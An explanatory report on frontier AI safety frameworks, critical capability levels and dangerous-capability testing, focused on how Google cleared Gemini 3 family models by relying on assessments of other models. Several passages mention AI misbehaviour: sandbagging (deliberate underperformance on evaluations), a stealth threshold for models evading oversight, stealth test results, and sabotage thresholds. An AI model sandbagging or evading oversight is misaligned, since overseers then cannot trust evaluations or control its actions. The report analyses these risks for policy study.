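# Frontier safety frameworks and critical capability levels: when does a model need its own dangerous-capability evaluation?

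## What are frontier safety frameworks, and why are some models not tested under them?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Developers do not run these tests on every model they release. In December 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reported no separate frontier safety evaluation of Flash and relied on the results for Pro, the more capable model.

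### The if-then structure

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change over time, describes their common structure: the developer sets capability thresholds, promises to test whether its models have crossed them, and states what will happen if they have.

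A capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level (CCL), describes something a model could do that would make severe harm feasible. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for the rules that link thresholds to safeguards. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

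OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model at "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and it must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at "Critical" capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and it must have sufficient safeguards during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a model has such capabilities if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's inability to rule them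 out was enough to trigger the Critical rule, even though it had not classified Astra as Critical at that point. It tightened its security controls and paused any work on the model that did not meet them.

To release an untested model without the extra safeguards, a developer still needs a reason to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. For Gemini 3 Flash, the developer relied on results from a different model.

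Not every framework has the full structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's had none. Nine policies addressed when or how often to evaluate, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

### Origins and spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a "living document" for tracking, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each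 would publish a framework, and four more companies joined later. According to the publication dates Zhu collected, seven of the twelve frameworks came out in February 2025, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI, whose framework was a draft.

The list still had only twelve developers when Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks in 2026. The other five are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and the coding company Magic. Some large developers are missing. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) among the companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

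The frameworks began as voluntary promises and have since gained some legal force. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send every update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.

The frameworks also change often. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and Google DeepMind version 3.1 by April. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Zhu compared consecutive versions commitment by commitment and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document. Language models did much of the classification and no second human checked it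 independently, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but the pattern held when Zhu left out any single company.

In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its framework without changing the version number. The new text covered only models that exceed the capabilities of the frontier, and no longer those that match them.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would contribute to severe harm. In the simplest kind, an automated task, evaluators give the model questions with known answers, or software with a known flaw to exploit, and a program scores the attempts. Automated tasks are easy to repeat on every new model, and the scores are easy to compare. But the tasks differ from real attempts to cause harm, so a high score on a virology quiz does not show that anyone could build a weapon with the model's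 help.

Expert red teaming comes closer. Specialists, such as biologists or professional hackers, spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They then judge whether the help was correct and whether it went beyond what a textbook or search engine provides. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and how long they have.

A human uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers typically give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare their results on the same task. This design fits the wording of many thresholds. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. These studies are slow because researchers must recruit the participants, supervise them and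 grade their work.

Developers usually combine several assessment methods. METR reports that Anthropic assessed biological risk from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, testing how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research skills. A full assessment is the complete set of evaluations and expert judgments used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The outside expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute index gave no company better than a C+ for risk assessment.

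All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A tester who asks a hard question once, with no tools, learns only what the model does by default. A determined user would do more than that, so testers let the model write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), sample many answers and keep the best (best-of-N), give the model software tools, or train it further on the kind of task being tested.

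Elicitation matters most when a model fails a dangerous task, because the failure may reflect rushed testing rather than a lack of ability. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval encouraged rushed elicitation. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison addressed elicitation.

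A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks for which it is still developing evaluations.

Even a careful assessment may end in a judgment call. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a developer uses such a judgment to clear a second model, the same uncertainty applies to that model.

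### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capabilities, propensities, and safeguards are easy to confuse. Capabilities are what the model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do. Safeguards are measures that stop users, or the model itself, from turning a capability into harm, such as refusal training, filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on who gets access. For example, a model might be able to explain how to synthesize a nerve agent (capability), rarely do so unprompted (propensity), and have a filter that blocks questions about it (safeguard).

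Thresholds mostly concern capability. Frameworks commonly require developers to evaluate a model before applying safeguards, then analyze the remaining risk afterwards. Testing without safeguards first makes sense because safeguards can fail. Users find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can remove the refusals.

Some developers have also measured propensity. According to Zhu, xAI's December 2025 framework accepted a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark stayed below 50%. Such a score describes the model's behavior but doesn't measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

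Google DeepMind reports testing Gemini 3 Flash itself with automated checks for content policy violations and unjustified refusals, and with manual red teaming by specialists that included child safety. These tests mainly cover behavior and safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, the model card refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro.

### How one model becomes many

Developers usually train a large model at great expense and then derive other models from it. Together, they form a model family.

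Developers can make a smaller member by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger model's answers to many prompts. The small model costs less to run and keeps some of the larger model's ability, though not necessarily the same share in every subject. Developers can also train a small model separately on similar data. Google's card describes Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" but does not name the method.

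Other members of a model family are updates, which a developer makes by training an existing model further and releasing it under a new version number. This training can make an update considerably more capable than the original model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, through further training or by adding features such as tool use.

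A single model can also reach customers in several forms. Gemini 3 Flash has "thinking levels", which let customers choose how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it answers. Models often solve harder problems when they reason for longer. Developers may also offer the public a version with strict safeguards and vetted users a version with looser ones. The two versions carry different risks, even though their underlying capability may be the same.

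A reference model is one whose evaluation result the developer also relies on for another model. A sibling model is any other member of the same family, whether smaller, cheaper or updated. In the Google case, Gemini 3 Pro is the reference model and Gemini 3 Flash is the sibling.

A smaller version of a model does not always fall into a lower risk category. METR notes that OpenAI found that both o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini reached its "medium" level for biological risk, because both could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. "Medium" was a level in OpenAI's earlier framework, below the point at which the strictest rules applied. The smaller model may still have been less dangerous, since a single category can hold models of quite different ability.

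Developers now release models weeks apart, but Anthropic found even three months between rounds of evaluation too short for good elicitation. Fully assessing every sibling, update and setting would either delay releases or leave evaluators with less time for each model, including the most capable ones. A developer can instead run a screening check, a quicker comparison that decides whether a full assessment is needed, or argue directly from the reference model's result. The argument for Flash is that if the stronger model could not reach the threshold, the weaker one should not reach it either. The strength of this argument depends on what "weaker" means, how well the developer tested the stronger model, and how far below the threshold that model fell.

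## How is a critical capability level defined, and how is it tested?

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level (CCL) by working backwards from severe harm. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026), analysts first identify the main foreseeable paths through which a model could lead to severe harm. They then define the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have for someone to follow one of those paths.

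To attack a power grid, for example, attackers must find a weakness in the operator's network, write software that exploits it, and move through the network undetected. A model that can't help with the steps that hold real attackers back adds little to the danger, however good it is at other things.

A CCL is meant to be a necessary condition for harm, so a model's failure to reach it in testing can count as evidence of safety. But this inference covers only the paths to harm that the analysts thought of, and it holds only if the listed capabilities are necessary. Someone might cause the same harm with a model that lacks one of them, for example by hiring a person with the missing skill.

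### The current levels

Version 3.1 has five CCLs. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The other two concern machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), where a capable model could speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to manage it. Google DeepMind also added two tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

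| Level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough, in Google's reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, which could reasonably add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
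| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already sped up AI development, so that AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None given |
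| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Can discover enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None given |

"Expected harm" combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. For the misuse levels, Google DeepMind measures the added harm relative to a world without generative AI.

The security levels describe how well a model's weights are protected against theft. They follow a scale from the research organization RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with background checks, round-the-clock threat hunting, and other defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

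These recommendations depend on who could steal and use the model, as well as on the size of the harm. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help probably could not steal a model, so it recommends only level 2+. It recommends level 4 for full automation of AI research because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much stronger ones. It also says that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4, and it allows itself lower security if that matches the protection of similar models elsewhere.

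### Alert thresholds and their consequences

A model can improve between rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level (CCL). The threshold flags that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set the size of this buffer. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design its tests so that a model would set off the alert before it came within that distance of a CCL. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

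Version 3.1 has no such figure. An alert threshold may now be based on test scores, expert assessments and other information. Google DeepMind may move the threshold or test more often if the rate of progress makes the buffer too small.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, analysts assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards and stronger security. But if the analysts conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, which makes sense if it was set too low. Reaching the threshold therefore commits the company to an assessment and a plan, but not to any particular safeguard.

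A model that reaches a TCL needs a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains after safeguards. An internal governance body must accept that risk before Google releases the model outside the company. For the stealth level, the assessments recur and also cover high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's own security infrastructure.

When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. Google can take other companies' models into account in this argument, because its release may add little risk if a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. For the misuse CCLs, Google needs deployment safeguards only for external release and can keep using and developing the model internally without them. Weight security is a condition for both external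 release and further development.

If a model has reached neither a TCL nor a CCL, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company still applies its ordinary safeguards, and sometimes extra ones as a precaution, but it doesn't have to produce a residual risk assessment or a safety case. Approval depends entirely on the finding that the model reached neither level, and a mistake in that finding might not be discovered until after release.

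To guard against such a mistake, Google DeepMind says that if it cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a CCL, it will label the model accordingly and apply safeguards. This happened with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in the CBRN domain. After further analysis, the company concluded that the model was below the CCL.

### From definition to verdict: the cyber level and Gemini 3 Pro

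Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) shows how the company reaches such a finding. Version 3.0 of the framework was in force at the time, but the cyber CCL has the same wording in the current version.

Google DeepMind first developed a threat model, based on the concern that an AI model might make serious cyberattacks much cheaper. It studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions on their target. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every phase, and the team estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

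No test measures that price directly. As a proxy, Google DeepMind used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They cover reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. The company developed 50 challenges with an outside partner and rated 12 of them hard, meaning they would suit an experienced professional. Each challenge isolates a single bottleneck, such as writing software to exploit a known flaw.

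Gemini 3 Pro could run commands, write Python programs and search the web. Evaluators gave it 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. Under this generous rule, a model with only a 4% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of solving the challenge (1 − 0.96⁷⁵). The test can therefore detect abilities that an ordinary user would rarely see.

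Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Google DeepMind also gave it better tools and more steps per attempt than earlier models had, so the improvement may not come entirely from the model.

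This result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. The company does not state which score triggers the alert.

To decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the CCL, Google DeepMind used a newer and harder set of 13 challenges. Each simulates a complete attack in several stages, so the model might have to find a way in, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw. In preliminary results, the model solved none of them from start to finish. Outside testers, whom the company does not name, also found that it struggled with hard tasks. Google DeepMind's experts concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, and the company released it with cyber safeguards as a precaution.

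Thirteen failures are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out such attacks alone. However, the CCL concerns uplift, and a human attacker can take over wherever the model gets stuck. A model that solves 11 of 12 bottleneck tasks might make an attack much cheaper without completing one by itself. Google DeepMind's threat model is about this cost reduction, but the company published no estimate of it.

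The sample of 13 challenges is also small. If they were drawn at random from a larger pool, a model able to solve one in five of that pool would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The published numbers make it hard to judge how far below the CCL the model was, though none of this shows that the verdict was wrong.

### The other verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro

In the CBRN domain, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red teaming. It also considered preliminary results from a randomized laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with novices. The experts found Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally accurate, but the answers contained little that was not already on the web, and most lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. The answers mainly saved time, which the company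 judged insufficient to reach the CCL.

The manipulation test was a study of 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did. It showed no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alert threshold.

To test AI research ability, the company used most of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take skilled people several hours each. Gemini 3 Pro's total score was well below the alert threshold. In an exploratory test of misalignment risk, the model solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

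Some of these results come from an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN evaluations and its stealth and situational awareness tests on "a similar earlier version", and the outside testers also had an earlier version. The company then checked that the final version did not differ materially in capability, and ran limited additional tests for CBRN. The assessment of the reference model itself therefore relied partly on results from an earlier version, although the two versions were presumably much more alike than Pro and Flash.

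### Where judgment enters

Version 3.1 of the framework does not define "severe scale" by a number of deaths or a sum of money. It does not quantify "substantially", "sufficient" or "material" either. A reader cannot tell from the definition of the cyber CCL how many of the 13 complete attacks a model would have to solve to reach it.

The definitions leave several decisions to experts, who must choose the scenarios, estimate the harm, decide what a test score means for a real attacker, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind calls its CBRN harm estimates "highly uncertain". For AI research, it does not try to calculate the harm, because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical data. It acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

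Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* were more specific. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs, including one for a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, with a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. Version 2.0 (February 2025) set the cyber uplift level at a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more" compared with 2024 technology. Its research level gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and its CBRN level referred to a "mass casualty event". Version 2.0 also dropped a level for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves, because a new section on misalignment mostly covered that risk.

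Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) replaced the figures in the misuse levels with "severe scale". It also added the manipulation level and dropped a separate CCL for automating attacks on poorly protected organizations. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that Google had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

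Version 3.1 added the TCLs and raised the security recommendation for the misuse CCLs from 2 to 2+. It also changed the exploratory misalignment CCL for stealth and situational awareness into a TCL, with almost the same wording but explicit rules for accepting the risk.

The wording of the AI research level also changed. In version 1.0 it covered a model that "could" accelerate research, in version 2.0 one that "can or has been used" to do so, and since version 3.0 one that "has been used" to do so. On a literal reading of the current wording, a model reaches this level only after AI progress has sped up, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold or from tests for the automation level.

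Changing how a critical capability level is defined can change whether a model reaches its alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the older framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind attributes the difference to the new framework being better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, since knowledge of laboratory protocols is only part of what an attacker needs. But it means that "below the alert threshold" results under the two versions are not directly comparable.

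### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic sets four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since 8 July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons:

- **Non-novel weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
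- **Novel weapons:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and experts of whom the world has perhaps hundreds.

A third threshold covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Unlike Google DeepMind's misuse CCLs, this threshold depends partly on how people use the model, because a system with no access to sensitive assets would not meet it. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

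Its fourth threshold, for automated research, has the most precise wording of the four. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains what doubling means with an example. If computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

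Anthropic revised even this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, writing that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant, since that trend might continue.

Google DeepMind usually has one CCL for each kind of harm, while OpenAI has two levels. High is for capabilities that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for those that open unprecedented ones. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), OpenAI wrote that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended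 systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every step. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, and in a separate internal test it found two real flaws that nobody had known about.

Astra's result is easier to interpret than Gemini 3 Pro's because two genuine discoveries show that a model can find unknown flaws. A failed test may only reflect weak elicitation, so it is harder for developers to prove that a model has not reached a capability level than to prove that it has.

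The three companies also measure uplift from different starting points. Google DeepMind's misuse levels use a world without generative AI as the baseline. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021. A model below one company's threshold is therefore not necessarily below another's.

### The criticism and the reply

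Critics object that the levels are vague and that the company that wrote them also decides whether a model has reached them. One early critic titled a review of version 1.0 *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. A more recent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the TCLs and the higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin. It mainly criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The same problem affects decisions about whether to accept a risk, because the field has no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk (METR, 2025).

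The developers reply that the science is too immature for precise rules. Google DeepMind referred to "the nascency of the underlying science" in version 1.0 and still describes the science of risk assessment as developing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring a sixfold buffer between its models and its thresholds because, it wrote, the science of evaluations was not yet advanced enough to predict the buffer's precise size with confidence. It also found that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger too early, and it now asks for an argument that draws on all the evidence.

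The reply has some force. Hacking challenges cannot directly measure a tenfold cost reduction, so experts would still have to interpret the scores even with a seemingly exact threshold like "ten times cheaper". But a figure gives outsiders something to check. Google DeepMind published figures in version 2.0, when the science was no more mature than it is now, so immaturity cannot fully explain why it removed them.

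Immature science also doesn't justify keeping the final judgment inside the company. If anything, a decision that depends on expert opinion needs a second opinion more than other decisions do. Anthropic concedes part of this point, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind let outside groups test Gemini 3 Pro with methods of their own choosing and considered their findings, but Google itself decided that the model had reached no CCL and that it would launch the model.

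## When does Google evaluate a model, and when does it rely on another?

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Google published model cards for nine general-purpose models in the Gemini 3 family. It reported full assessments of three of them (3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash) and relied on one of those assessments for each of the other six. Google had announced a similar practice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier flagship. According to Fortune, a spokesperson said then that Google would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

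### The rule for new models and later versions

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For a later version of the same model, it repeats the assessment only if two conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes that this gain could materially undermine its reason for accepting the model's risk.

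If an update makes a model much better at translating Finnish, the gain is material but doesn't affect whether the model can help someone attack a power grid, so Google can keep its earlier conclusion. An update that lets the model complete long programming projects on its own is more worrying, because Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of Google's multi-stage attack simulations, and a version that handles long tasks better might finish some of them.

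How an update could undermine a verdict depends on how Google reached that verdict. If the original model was below every CCL, an update matters if it might supply the missing capabilities. If the original model had reached a CCL, the verdict depends on its safeguards, and an update could matter even without reaching a new CCL, for example by making whatever gets past the safeguards more useful to an attacker.

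Google DeepMind merges the two conditions in the framework's glossary. It defines a material capability increase as a gain that "we believe could materially undermine" the justification for accepting the risk. Its example is a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor had not reached. That example doesn't help Google decide whether to run a full assessment, because it would need to run one to find out whether the version had reached the CCL.

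### The screening check

To apply the rule, Google DeepMind uses a screening check it calls a "material capability change assessment". It runs the check on various versions of a model when it finishes a round of post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The check is based on the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks.

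Google already has most of this information by the time it prepares a release, so the check takes little extra work. But none of it measures a dangerous capability directly. Google therefore "may" add light-weight versions of its early warning evaluations, such as the automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the TCLs and CCLs. These tests could catch a dangerous gain that the general benchmarks miss, but the framework doesn't require them.

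Google compares a new version of a model with the last one that went through a full assessment, even if it has released others since. If it compared each version only with the previous release, small gains could add up unnoticed. For example, three successive 10% improvements make a model about 33% better (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

The rule also depends on what counts as the same model. Google DeepMind treats two versions as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It defines frontier models as those with general reasoning and agentic abilities that approach or exceed those of other Google models. The European Union's code of practice has its own test for when two models are similar.

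A smaller relative of a flagship model could therefore fall under any of three rules. If it is a new frontier model, Google must assess it fully. If it is a later version of an assessed model, Google must run the screening check. If it is not on the frontier, Google "may" run the check to see whether the model needs a full assessment.

The Flash models are difficult to classify. Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Flash as built on the "reasoning foundation" of 3 Pro, which suggests a shared origin but does not settle whether the two came from one training run. Later Flash models scored so well that it is hard to see them as anything but frontier models, so they could go without a full assessment only if they counted as later versions of a model that had received one.

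Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases outside the company, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, that decision requires a safety case. In these cases, Google assumes the model has reached the relevant level and justifies the release by the limited access.

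### From a compute interval to a judgment about capability

Version 1.0 set a numerical schedule for evaluations, with a sixfold compute interval and a three-month interval for fine-tuning. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped this schedule and said only that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". Version 3.1 has the two conditions above and no interval.

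A capability test can detect improvements that a compute threshold misses, because better post-training can improve a model considerably with little additional computation. Version 1.0 dealt with this through the three-month clause. However, a developer can't easily dispute a sixfold increase in compute or a calendar date, whereas it can interpret "material" to suit itself.

The time between rounds of testing also affects what Google can infer when a model stays below an alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a frontier model does not reach the alert threshold for a CCL, Google can assume that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the CCL.

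Let A be the alert threshold, C the CCL, and g the most that capability could increase before the next round of evaluations. If a model is below A, any successor before that round will be below A + g. It will therefore stay below the CCL as long as the safety buffer, C − A, is at least g.

Google DeepMind wrote in the card that it tests at "a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, but it did not give the interval. Outsiders therefore can't estimate g or judge whether the buffer is large enough. The reasoning also fails once a model has reached the alert threshold, because nothing guarantees that its successors will stay below A + g. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber threshold in November 2025, so from then on Google needed another reason to clear a new model in that domain.

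The dates of the model cards show that full assessments can be further apart under the new practice. Google published its results for 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, three months after those for 3 Pro. The next full assessment it reported for a Gemini 3 model was for 3.7 Flash on 13 August, almost six months later. At least three months after 3.1 Pro but before 3.7 Flash, Google released three models that relied on 3.1 Pro's results. A strict three-month rule would probably have required another round of tests before the last two. The comparison is rough because version 1.0 described the interval as an aim, measured it in "fine-tuning progress" rather than calendar time, and did not cover publication dates.

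### How Google cleared the Gemini 3 models

The table shows the eight general-purpose models that followed Gemini 3 Pro. The dates come from *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of the cards, and the reasons come from the cards themselves.

| Model | Card dated | Built on | Basis of the frontier safety verdict | Google's reason for relying on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 3 Pro | 3 Pro | "Less capable" than 3 Pro |
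| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 3 Pro | Its own full assessment | None needed |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 Mar 2026 | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | "Less capable" than 3.1 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro, plus extra cyber tests | No meaningful new capabilities or material gains with respect to frontier safety |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 Jul 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro | No meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the framework's domains |
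| 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro, plus extra cyber tests | Same as for 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 3.6 Flash | Its own full assessment | None needed |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash | Same as for 3.5 Flash-Lite, but compared with 3.7 Flash |

Google sometimes relied on results for a model other than the parent. It built 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3 Pro but used its results for 3.1 Pro, the strongest model it had assessed by then. Google had tested 3.1 Pro mostly in Deep Think mode, in which the model spends more computation on each answer. A small model would therefore have to exceed 3.1 Pro's near-best performance before those results stopped covering it.

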